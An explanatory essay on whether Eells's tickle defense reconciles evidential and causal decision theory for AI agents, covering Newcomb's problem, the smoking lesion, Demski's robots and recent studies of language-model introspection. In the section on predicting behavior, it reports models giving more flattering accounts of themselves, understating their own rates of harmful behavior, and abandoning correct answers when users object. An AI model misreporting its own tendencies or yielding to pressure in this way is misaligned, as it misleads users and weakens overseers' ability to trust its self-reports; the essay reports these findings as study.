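# Does Ellery Eells's tickle defense hold for AI agents that know their own code?

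## Eells's argument and the self-knowledge it requires

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. The agent lists its possible acts and the possible states of the world, assigns a number (a utility) to each outcome, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities. Philosophers have argued for about half a century over which probabilities to use in that average. In the early 1980s Ellery Eells, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, tried to remove much of this disagreement with an argument about self-knowledge that became known as the tickle defense.

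Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to use the probability of each state conditional on the act. The agent works out how likely each state would be if it learned that it was going to perform the act, and then picks the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to hold fixed whatever the act cannot affect and to count only what the act would bring about. On the description in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, one rule favors auspicious acts and the other efficacious ones. For an act A and two states S1 and S2 that A cannot influence, Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives formulas that come to this:

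EDT: U(S1 & A) × P(S1 | A) + U(S2 & A) × P(S2 | A)

CDT: U(S1 & A) × P(S1) + U(S2 & A) × P(S2)

The only difference is the "given A" in the EDT line, which can change the ranking of acts only if an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

Newcomb's problem is the most famous case where evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree. A predictor has already filled two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box or both. Huttegger supposes that the chance of the million is 90% for someone who takes one box and 10% for someone who takes both. EDT then recommends taking one box, because it values that choice at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. CDT recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and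 the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one.

In the smoking lesion, a more everyday case, a hidden lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to smoke, but smoking itself does no harm. Tobacco companies made a similar claim in the 1950s, according to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, when they attributed the link between smoking and cancer to a gene that produced both. If they had been right, giving up cigarettes would have protected nobody, yet EDT seems to favor giving them up. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells accepted that nearly everyone finds the causal answer correct in such everyday cases, and he thought it correct in Newcomb's problem too. But he denied that anyone had to abandon EDT to reach it.

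### The lesion in numbers

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, half have the lesion, which always leads to cancer. Cancer is worth −100 and smoking is worth 10. The desire to smoke occurs in 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of those without it. Of the people with the desire, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it.

| | People | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, desire | 400 | 360 | 40 |
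| Lesion, no desire | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| No lesion, desire | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| No lesion, no desire | 400 | 40 | 360 |

Of the 500 smokers, 370 (74%) have the lesion, compared with 130 (26%) of the 500 abstainers. An agent that knows only these totals expects 10 − 74 = −64 from smoking and −26 from abstaining, so under EDT it abstains. Under CDT the chance of a lesion is 50% whatever the agent does, which gives −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining.

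Suppose the agent now notices that it wants a cigarette. It belongs to the 500 people with the desire, 400 of whom have the lesion. Of the 450 in that group who smoke, 360 (80%) have the lesion. Of the 50 who abstain, 40 (also 80%) have it. Once the agent knows it has the desire, smoking gives it no further evidence of the lesion. EDT now gives −70 for smoking and −80 for abstaining, so the agent smokes. An agent that notices no desire has a 20% chance of the lesion whether or not it smokes. It smokes too, because EDT gives −10 for smoking and −20 for abstaining.

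Philosophers say that the desire screens off the act from the lesion. In general, A screens off B from C when learning B gives no further information about C to someone who already knows A. A tickle is an inner sign that screens off the act from its hidden cause, such as a felt craving through which that cause influences the choice.

### What Eells assumed

Some hidden causes produce no felt craving, so Eells needed a reason to think that a rational agent would always have some inner sign of the cause. He found that reason in how rational agents come to act.

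Eells first assumes, in the passage of his 1982 book that Huttegger quotes, that the hidden cause gets a rational person to act by giving that person beliefs and desires that make the act the best option, and that the person believes the cause works this way. The defense can fail if the cause also affects the act by another route. In a modified example, among people with the desire, 95% of those with the lesion smoke but only 70% of those without it do. The group still contains 450 smokers and 50 abstainers, but 380 of the smokers have the lesion (84%), against 20 of the abstainers (40%), so an EDT agent abstains even if it is fully aware of its craving.

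The agent must also know its own beliefs and desires, at least by the time it decides. It must know the rule it uses to choose an act based on them, and believe that the hidden cause has not interfered with that rule. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, quotes Eells's reason for the last requirement, which is that training, genes and whatever else makes a person rational will overwhelm any influence of the hidden cause on how the person reasons. This is fairly plausible for a human smoker, since a lesion that produces cravings need not also impair reasoning, but it is still an empirical assumption about the hidden cause.

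Khan sets out the remaining steps, where T is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C is the hidden cause and A is the act. If C affects A only through T, then P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C). The agent is certain of T, so T can be dropped, giving P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). The act is then no longer evidence of the cause or the cancer, and the EDT formula becomes the CDT formula.

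Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, pointed out that Eells's premises make the agent's *choice* independent of the hidden state, while the payoffs depend on what the agent *does*. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, two prisoners must each decide whether to confess, and each does better by confessing whatever the other does. Each also thinks that if he slips and does the opposite of what he chose, the other has probably slipped the same way. The prisoners' beliefs and desires do not cause the slips, so introspection cannot remove the correlation. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, had tried to answer this objection in advance, in a version of the defense that relied only on the nature of rational deliberation and not on a common cause. As Armendt quotes them, an agent that expects such slips is, to that extent,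 in a situation where standards of rational decision do not apply. Armendt answered that the standards stop applying only when the act has become inevitable. He seems to be right, since a robot with an unreliable motor still has to decide which way to turn.

### Learning from one's own deliberation

The argument so far takes T for granted, and Huttegger thinks the most glaring gap lies there. Are these the beliefs the agent starts with, or ones it forms while it thinks? Eells called T a "metatickle", a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires, and in Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, he gave an account of how an agent could acquire one. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, summarizes the process. The agent calculates expected utilities and leans towards an act. It then treats the leaning as new information, recalculates, adjusts its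 leaning, and goes on until nothing changes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that catches itself leaning towards one box has learned something about what the predictor probably foresaw. By the end, Eells held, its own state of mind will have told it everything the act could tell it, and it will take both boxes. (Richard Jeffrey, whose version of EDT Eells was defending, had a related idea in ratifiability, the requirement that a choice still look best once the agent knows that it is the choice it will make.)

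The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled the process and reached a different result. Huttegger reconstructs the model from two assumptions. The first is that the agent grows more confident that it will perform whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. The second is that as the agent becomes nearly certain that it will take one box, or nearly certain that it will take both, the difference between the chance of the million given one box and the chance given both boxes shrinks to zero.

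Suppose the agent starts undecided. The million is then much more probable given that it takes one box than given that it takes both, so one box looks better and the agent leans toward it. As it does, the gap between those two probabilities narrows. With Newcomb's payoffs, one box is better only while the gap exceeds $1,000/$1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point, so the two acts tie before the agent becomes certain, and it stops there. If anything moves it closer to one box, taking both looks better and it moves back. Only an agent that begins nearly sure of taking both boxes ends up certain of it. The rest remain almost settled on one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". CDT says that taking one box is wrong, so this is not the agreement between evidential and causal decision theory that Eells had promised.

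Eells replied that agents feel an urgency to act, which drives them out of indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that a tendency to hurry or dawdle is not part of an agent's preferences, and that Eells had therefore in effect written a new decision theory. He adds that it is unclear whether haste would push the agent towards taking two boxes rather than one.

Huttegger's own repair is to change the second of Skyrms's assumptions. An agent need not stop deliberating just because two acts have equal expected utility. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional chances move towards each other throughout deliberation, however sure the agent is of its choice, and even when the expected utilities tie. The agent may still drift towards taking one box at first, but the gap between the chances eventually falls below the threshold, after which taking both boxes has the higher expected utility.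 Huttegger finds that, for a wide class of such models, deliberation ends in taking both boxes from practically any starting point.

This comes close to assuming what Eells set out to prove, because the model itself contains a force that closes the gap. Whether a particular agent's thinking contains such a force depends on the agent, and Huttegger acknowledges that it may not. He expects the gap to close for an agent with "integrity", one whose choice rests purely on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule it endorses. An agent that believes the predictor knows more about its decision-making than it does itself has no reason to expect the gap to close.

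The gap need not close completely, and how small it must be depends on the stakes. In the lesion example, EDT recommends smoking once the chance of a lesion given smoking is less than 10 percentage points above the chance given abstaining. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking both boxes only once the chances of the million given each choice are within a tenth of a percentage point. Fairly crude introspection could therefore be enough in the lesion example but nowhere near enough in Newcomb's problem.

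### When the correlation goes and the disagreement stays

Even an agent that does break the correlation may not make the choice CDT recommends. Khan ran Huttegger's model on a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death, a reliable predictor, has an appointment with the agent in either Damascus or Aleppo, and each city starts to look deadly as soon as the agent settles on it. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo reduces the payoff by 1. An EDT agent that doesn't deliberate stays in Damascus, since Death will probably be waiting wherever it goes and staying avoids the penalty. A CDT agent cannot settle on a city, or, in the philosopher James Joyce's deliberative version of CDT, it flees with probability 0.474.

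Khan proves that staying and fleeing tie when two chances add up to 0.9: the chance that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent stays, and the chance that Death is in Aleppo given that it flees. Suppose deliberation brings these chances together by moving each the same distance, which Khan considers the most plausible way. Their sum then never changes. An agent that starts with 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, therefore ends certain of staying, and one whose chances add up to less than 0.9 ends certain of fleeing. To reach 0.474 through deliberation, the agent would need a different path and a lucky match between the speeds of two processes. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because the tie there depends on the difference between the chances, which deliberation gradually eliminates.

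Sobel found a similar problem in 1986, which he called the Popcorn Problem. A filmgoer is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that a subliminal signal flashes on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go for some if and only if the signal moves him. Going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so under EDT he leans towards going. The leaning makes popcorn seem likelier, which strengthens the leaning, until he is convinced that there is popcorn whether he goes or not. Act and state are now independent, as Eells wanted, but the filmgoer still goes to buy popcorn that has sold out. Sobel notes that a manager who stocks popcorn by predicting his customers could replace the signal, which would meet the objection that a subliminal signal breaks Eells's rules by bypassing beliefs and desires.

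Khan's and Sobel's cases arise for the same reason. Screening off makes the EDT and CDT formulas agree for a given set of beliefs, but it doesn't restrict which beliefs the agent has reasoned itself into by then. The smoking lesion avoids this problem because smoking is better by 10 whatever the agent believes about the lesion.

### From people to programs

The oldest objection to the tickle defense bears most directly on machines. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), conceded that the defense works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But something besides beliefs and desires may influence the choices of a partly rational agent, or the agent may be unable to tell how strong its beliefs and desires are until it acts. Such an agent can face a real Newcomb problem, and it needs advice too. Eells himself, in a passage that Sobel quotes, allowed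 that a decision theory ought to apply to "less sophisticated agents".

Huttegger has two answers. First, CDT is also demanding, since the agent has to weigh every relevant causal relationship, and few people can. Second, to compare two theories as guides, one should compare their best versions, each used by an agent able to carry it out. He adds the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that access to one's own beliefs need not be conscious, since if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. These are fair philosophical points, but they are less help to someone who builds or studies a particular agent, which may have less self-knowledge than the best version of the theory requires.

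An artificial agent, though, might have plenty of self-knowledge. In 2014 the alignment researcher Benya Fallenstein described a long-standing unease about basing the objection to EDT on the smoking lesion, since a machine could be expected to know its own utility function. It would know whether it valued smoking, update on that fact, and then behave correctly. Fallenstein offered a stock-trading example as a better objection. The remark is persuasive but limited, because a program that can read its own code might know any of three quite different things about itself.

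An AI agent that knows its own code might know its goals, in the sense that it can state its utility function. Fallenstein grants this much. Knowing its goals serves the same purpose for the agent as noticing the craving does for the smoker, but it does not rule out a second route from the hidden cause to the act, like the one that left smokers with an 84% chance of having the lesion and abstainers with a 40% chance.

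An agent might have a stronger kind of knowledge, that of its policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action in its current situation. A lesion that weakens resolve as well as stirring desire can change behavior only by changing those probabilities, so an agent that knows them has already accounted for the lesion's whole influence. Chance then determines which action the agent takes, and that action is further evidence about the lesion only if the lesion also biases the random draw, as it would with van Fraassen's slips.

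The agent might also be able to derive its action by working out, before it acts, what its code will output. Having the code does not guarantee this. A person can read every line of a chess program and still be unable to name its next move without running it, and for an agent examining itself, the computation to run is the deliberation it is already in the middle of. If the agent does derive its action, it gives every other action probability zero. The standard definition of P(S | A) is P(S & A) divided by P(A), so P(S | A) is then undefined for each of those other actions, and the agent cannot use it to compare them with the one it will take.

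## Agents that cannot see their own goals: Demski's robots and today's language models

A program can use its goals in every decision and still have no beliefs about what they are. The alignment researcher Abram Demski designed such an agent in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017). A "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument, here the argument that the smoking lesion counts against EDT.

Demski thought the original smoking lesion story was ill-posed. People with the lesion are supposed to smoke more, but if everyone follows EDT and knows the story, everyone abstains, with or without the lesion. A sound example needs a hidden cause that still affects what EDT agents do, so Demski used the utility function as that cause.

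Each of Demski's robots has an epistemic module, which holds its beliefs about the world, and a decision module, which combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each act. The epistemic module has no access to the utility function, the source code, or the decision module's calculations. The robot can therefore learn about its goals only from what it does.

This blocks the tickle defense, which requires an agent to know its own desires by the time it decides. The robot feels no craving that would reveal its desires, and it can't learn them by deliberating, because the module that holds its beliefs receives no information about which action the calculation is favoring.

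### The smoking robots

Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at +10. The other half value it at −1, because tobacco costs money. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they don't know which type they are.

| | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter spares the robot |
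|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots also explore, taking every action with at least a small probability, so that expectations conditional on each action are defined. An EDT smoke-lover's choice then depends on what the other smoke-lovers do. If they smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover. The chance of destruction would be 50% either way, so smoking would be worth −40 and abstaining −50, and they would all start to smoke. But if they all smoked, nearly every smoker would be a smoke-lover. Smoking would then be worth about −90 and abstaining about 0, so they would all stop. The population settles between these extremes, where smoking and abstaining are worth the same.

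A commenter on Demski's post worked out where that point lies and checked it with a simulation. For a smoke-lover, smoking adds 10 and each extra percentage point of destruction risk subtracts 1, so smoking and abstaining tie when destruction is 10 percentage points more likely given smoking than given abstaining. Almost every robot abstains, so the chance of destruction given abstaining stays close to 50%, and a tie requires the chance given smoking to be 60%. That happens when smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the other robots, which smoke only when exploring. If the exploration rate is 1%, then 1.5% of smoke-lovers smoke and 1% of the others do. Both acts are then worth −50 to a smoke-lover.

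So nearly all the smoke-lovers give up something they value and get nothing for it, since the hunter destroys them anyway. A CDT smoke-lover puts the risk at 50% whether or not it smokes, so it smokes, with an expected utility of −40 rather than −50. An EDT smoke-lover that knew its type would also smoke, expecting −90 rather than −100, so EDT goes wrong here only because the robot does not know its own goals.

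The result holds for other mixtures of robots. Let n be the share of smoke-lovers. When n is below 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the exploration rate, where

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

When n is above 0.9, the chance of destruction given smoking cannot be 10 points higher than n, because it would exceed 100%. Enough smoke-lovers must smoke to bring the chance given abstaining down to 90%, and they do so with probability

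p = 10 − 9/n

The same formulas show how accurate a robot's introspection would have to be. Suppose each robot had a gauge that gave its epistemic module the robot's type and was right 80% of the time. Among the robots whose gauge reads "smoke-lover", 80% are smoke-lovers, so n is 0.8 for that group and k is 2.25. With a 1% exploration rate, smoke-lovers in the group would smoke only 2.25% of the time. They would smoke about 53% of the time if the gauge were right 95% of the time, and about 91% of the time if it were right 99% of the time. Moderately good self-knowledge hardly helps, because any increase in smoking among smoke-lovers makes smoking stronger evidence of being one.

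Another commenter suggested that the robots might rewrite themselves as CDT agents if the new program could consult the real utility function. Demski answered that robots that dislike smoking would refuse, because the function might favor smoking, and then the new program would smoke. They would rather write a dislike of smoking directly into the new program. But a robot's choice of what to write would itself be evidence of its type, just as smoking is.

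### A case where causal decision theory loses

Johannes Treutlein replied in a comment on the same post that this kind of ignorance can mislead CDT as well. In his variant, the robots do not mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking but then falls ill and loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth +10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter destroys and −90 to one that he spares. The other robots lose 100 by smoking whether or not the hunter destroys them, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

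A CDT smoke-lover gives itself a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so it values smoking at −40 and abstains. But the hunter destroys every smoke-lover before it can fall ill, so smoking would certainly have gained it 10. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be one, and the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill. It therefore values smoking at about +10 and smokes.

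EDT's success depends on what the other robots do. If robots smoke only through random exploration, and smoke-lovers do so no more often than the rest, smoking is no evidence of type, and its expected utility is −40 under EDT too. An EDT robot chooses to smoke only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers, so this population would keep abstaining under either theory.

A third commenter defended CDT's answer with a story that has the same payoffs, about a magic sword. The sword guides good people to heroic deeds and gives evil people a lifelong itch, and nobody knows which kind of person they are. If evil people are common, it seems wise to leave the sword alone. Someone who felt a warm glow at the thought of wielding it could infer that she was good, but the glow is what Eells would call a tickle, and the robots lack such inner evidence. This defense of CDT works well for someone who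 knows only how common evil people are, but it is weaker if she also knows that only good people ever pick up the sword, since everyone who does so then benefits.

Treutlein traced the trouble to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but still values that outcome with a smoke-lover's utilities. The −90 that deters the CDT robot is the payoff of a smoke-lover that the hunter spares, and no such robot exists. The robot could instead value each possibility with the utility function it would have if that possibility were true. Both types would then do the same calculation and choose the same act, so the act would be no evidence of their goals. But the robots would no longer act on their own preferences. In Demski's original problem, even robots that dislike smoking would smoke, because the calculation gives −45.5 for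 smoking and −50 for abstaining.

Demski nearly gave up on CDT because of Treutlein's variant, and he later offered a more everyday example. An absent-minded football fan can never remember which team is his favorite, but he knows that when he buys a team's merchandise on impulse, he almost always picks the right team. He loves owning his own team's things and hates owning another's. He has to decide whether to buy a team's mug.

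Suppose there are four mugs, the right one is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −10, and his impulse purchases are right 95% of the time. Under EDT, buying a mug has an expected value of 9, so he buys one. Under CDT, his favorite team is a hidden cause that his choice cannot affect. Each mug then has a 25% chance of being the right one and an expected value of −5, so he doesn't buy any.

Demski concluded that EDT confuses evidence with influence, while CDT discards the evidence along with the influence. To avoid both mistakes, he suggested choosing an act whose causal effects still look best once the agent takes into account having chosen it. This rule is close to ratifiability. Demski's smoke-lovers smoke under it, as they should. It helps the fan less, because buying any of the four mugs passes the test, and so does buying nothing.

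Self-knowledge removes the disagreement between the two theories in all these cases. A smoke-lover that knows its type smokes under both theories, in Demski's version and in Treutlein's, and a fan who remembers his team buys its mug. Eells was therefore right to trace the disagreement to these agents' lack of self-knowledge.

Other kinds of ignorance are harmless. One commenter imagined an agent deciding whether to attempt a mission with an even chance of success. Success is worth 100 and failure −1,000. The agent can first give up 10 to run a calculation that will put the chance of success at either 1% or 99%. The commenter thought that an EDT agent would usually run the calculation but would sometimes attempt the mission without it, because an agent that attempts the mission has presumably run the calculation and got 99%. Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows,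 including that it has not run the calculation. A result that does not yet exist cannot influence the choice, so the choice is no evidence of what the result will be.

### Why a model's weights do not tell it what it wants

Demski admitted that his robots were badly designed, but he did not think the design was unrealistic as an extrapolation from the AI systems of 2017. Language models, which have since become the main form of AI, can similarly act on a preference without knowing that they have it.

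A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model uses them in every calculation, much as Demski's decision module uses the utility function. But the model's input is text that does not normally describe the weights.

An AI agent with access to the right file could read its weights, but it would find a huge list of numbers, none labeled as a goal. To learn its goals, it would have to work out what the numbers do together, which human researchers are only beginning to manage. Reading the weights also wouldn't reveal the agent's next action, just as reading a chess program's code doesn't reveal the program's next move.

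Training might still happen to give a model true beliefs about itself. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that training does little to encourage such beliefs, because models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. For that task, knowledge about people is more useful than knowledge about the model itself, and the word "I" in the text almost never refers to the model.

### Can a model report its own preferences?

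Eells's defense requires an agent to know its desires, and researchers can test whether a model does by giving it preferences that it could not have guessed. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had randomly chosen weights on five features, such as ceiling height. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature.

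The models' reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights their choices revealed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The same models without the training scored close to zero, so common sense does not explain the result. Practice at reporting accurately for half of the characters raised the correlation to about 0.75 for the other half.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) ran a similar experiment on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at different stages of training. The version from early in training is the closest real counterpart to Demski's robots.

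| Qwen3-32B | Choices against intended preferences | Reports against actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the early stage the model acted on its preferences reliably but could barely report them. It then learned to report them without being trained to. Atkinson and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's layers, which process the input one after another. They added a new character to each version and measured which layers mattered most. Layer 38 mattered most for reporting, whether or not the reports were accurate. It also mattered most for choosing in models with accurate reports, but layer 49 did in models with inaccurate ones. The researchers suspect that the preference was stored too late in the network for the machinery that produces reports to use it. If so, the network would have developed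 by accident a separation like the one between Demski's two modules.

The comparison is limited, partly because the model acts out these preferences for a fictional character, and they may not behave like goals of its own. The early gap was also much smaller when the researchers let the model reason in writing before it answered. A model that cannot state a preference might still take it into account when it acts, since self-knowledge need not be conscious, as Stalnaker argued about people.

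An accurate report may also rely on signals that merely correlate with the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this "causal bypass" in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, and they found that ordinary training in self-report produces it. This matters for the tickle defense because, if a hidden cause changed the model's desires but not those signals, the model would go on reporting its old desires, and its act would again be evidence of the cause. Tang and colleagues reduced causal bypass by altering the internal values during training and teaching the model to report the altered ones.

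### Does a model know what it believes?

Eells's agent must know its beliefs as well as its desires. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models in a text game in which characters move objects between containers and walk in and out of a room. In one task, the model must say what a container holds, and it loses half a point if it asks a teammate first. It should ask if it left the room while others stayed behind, because its information may be out of date, but not if it saw the final move.

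No model did notably better than chance when it had to act immediately, although the newest models could identify when a *teammate's* information was out of date. Several models matched the human players when they could reason in writing first. Written reasoning lets a model write down facts about its own situation and read them before it acts, which is roughly what Eells expected deliberation to do. Models that act as agents usually reason first, so their failures when they answer immediately may matter less in practice.

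Eells's defense also requires that the hidden cause not interfere with the agent's reasoning, and that the agent believe this. A model that could detect tampering with its own processing would have grounds for that belief. Earlier experiments seemed to show that some models can detect such tampering. When researchers altered a model's internal activity by adding a pattern that represents a concept, the model sometimes detected the change.

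Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a control in which they left the model's internal activity alone and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported tampering in this case too. They still could not tell the two cases apart when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual. They say the experiments have not demonstrated introspection, but they do not claim that models are incapable of it. Detecting that something is unusual would not be enough for Eells, because the agent has to know which desire it has and whether its decision rule is intact.

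### Can a model predict what it will do?

The kind of deliberation that Skyrms and Huttegger modeled also requires an agent to have some idea of which way it is leaning. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this by showing models a multiple-choice question they had already answered, but not the answer they had given. He told them the answer was wrong and asked for a different one. To do this reliably, a model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. As a baseline, he told the models that their answer had been lost and asked them to choose again.

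Some recent models changed their answers more often than in the baseline, but the effect was modest, and they may have achieved it just by choosing more randomly. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the experiments, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 became less certain about which option to choose, which fits that explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became more certain, which is harder to explain without some ability to anticipate their own answers.

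Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models' knowledge of their own longer-run tendencies, which is closer to knowing one's policy. They measured how often models showed behaviors such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, then asked the models to predict these rates. The study covered nine sets of tests and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

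| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |

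The models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering did not show clearly better self-knowledge. The models did give more flattering answers about themselves, and the rates of harmful behavior they predicted were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

Evidence is mixed on whether models have special insight into themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own behavior did no better than other models trained on the same data. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behavior were more useful for predicting that behavior than explanations by other models, including stronger ones.

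The tickle defense requires less self-knowledge than Blandfort and Pawar asked for, because an agent only has to know its probabilities in the situation it is facing. They suspect that rates across many situations are difficult for a model to know for a structural reason. Training may be able to connect a model's report to what happens in the single pass through the network that produces an answer, but a rate across many situations depends on the weights as a whole and isn't represented in any one pass.

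Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by training them on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the kind of behavior they had trained on. But the training changed that behavior, so the models were partly describing their earlier behavior.

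## Agents that know their own policy: Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Language models know little about their own policies, but a program that could analyze its own code might know much more. In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (2017), Demski proved that EDT and CDT permit the same choices for an agent that knows its policy. He considered the proof a version of the tickle defense.

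### What the theorem assumes

Demski represents a decision problem as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an act, a CDT agent deletes the arrows that lead into the act and works out what the act would cause. An EDT agent leaves the arrows in place and works out what else is probably true if it performs the act. The two calculations can differ only if the act has causes that the agent doesn't already know.

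Each agent chooses a policy, and it may give an action more than a minimum probability only if its theory ranks that action highest. Demski then makes three assumptions:

- The agent explores, so every action has at least that minimum probability.
- The agent knows its policy when it evaluates its actions, and the policy still follows the rule. This is ratifiability, applied to policies instead of single acts.
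- Nothing but the policy influences the action. A hidden cause may affect which policy the agent has, but not the random draw that selects an action from it.

Applying ratifiability to policies matters because some problems, such as Death in Damascus, have no ratifiable act. If fleeing carries no penalty and Death can predict the agent's policy but not which city it will pick, then choosing each city with equal probability makes both acts equally good, so this policy is stable.

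For the proof, let C be a hidden cause, D the policy and A the action. C can affect A only through D, so P(C | A & D) = P(C | D). The agent is certain of D, so learning its action doesn't change the probability it assigns to C. Each action therefore has the same expected utility under both theories, and the same policies satisfy the rule. Khan's version of Eells's argument has the same structure, with the agent's beliefs and desires in place of D.

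The theorem does not determine which permitted policy an agent will choose. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents with the same policy each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable.

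One commenter objected that ratifiability requires more than introspection. An introspective EDT agent might have an accurate diagram of itself that includes its decision. When it considered smoking, it would suppose that it had decided to smoke and infer whatever usually causes that decision, so smoking would still be evidence of the lesion. To prevent this, the agent has to know what it has decided and hold that fixed even while considering acts that the decision makes very unlikely.

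The objection seems right. Demski suggested that an agent could learn its policy by reasoning about its source code, from experience, or by using a decision rule that searches for a stable policy. Only the last guarantees ratifiability, because the rule requires it. He acknowledged that his conclusion depends on ratifiability, but pointed out that CDT needs something like it anyway to handle certain problems.

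### Playing against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, two copies of a program each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), which reports an experiment with reinforcement learning (RL), uses these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
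| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

A CDT agent defects, because defecting gains it one more point than cooperating, whatever the copy does. An EDT agent that expects the copy to match its choice cooperates, because it expects 1 point from cooperating and 0 from defecting.

If the EDT agent now learns that it and its copy each cooperate with probability q, using independent random bits, its own action is no longer evidence about the copy's.

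Cooperate: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

Defect: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q

Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, so the only ratifiable policy is to cooperate as rarely as exploration allows. The EDT agent therefore behaves like the CDT agent.

Always defecting is also the worst policy for the pair. When both copies cooperate with probability q, each scores q × (2q − 1) + (1 − q) × 2q on average, which simplifies to q. Each copy's average score therefore rises from 0 when both always defect to 1 when both always cooperate.

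An agent that is unsure of q may still treat its action as some evidence about the copy's action. If it considers every value of q equally likely, the chance that the copy cooperates is 2/3 given that the agent cooperates and 1/3 given that it defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1/3 and defecting 2/3, so the agent still defects. In general, if its probability distribution over q has mean m and variance v, the gap between the two chances is v/(m(1 − m)). With these payoffs, an EDT agent cooperates only if the gap is more than 1/2, which requires it to think that q is probably close to 0 or 1.

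Newcomb's problem requires far better self-knowledge than the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the program with fresh random bits, and puts the million in the box if the copy takes one box. One-boxing then corresponds to cooperating, and two-boxing to defecting. An EDT agent takes both boxes only if the copy's probability of one-boxing is less than 0.001 higher given that the agent one-boxes than given that it two-boxes. If the agent starts by treating every rate of one-boxing as equally likely and then watches n test runs of itself, this difference is 1/(n + 3), so the agent needs at least 998 test runs before it takes both boxes.

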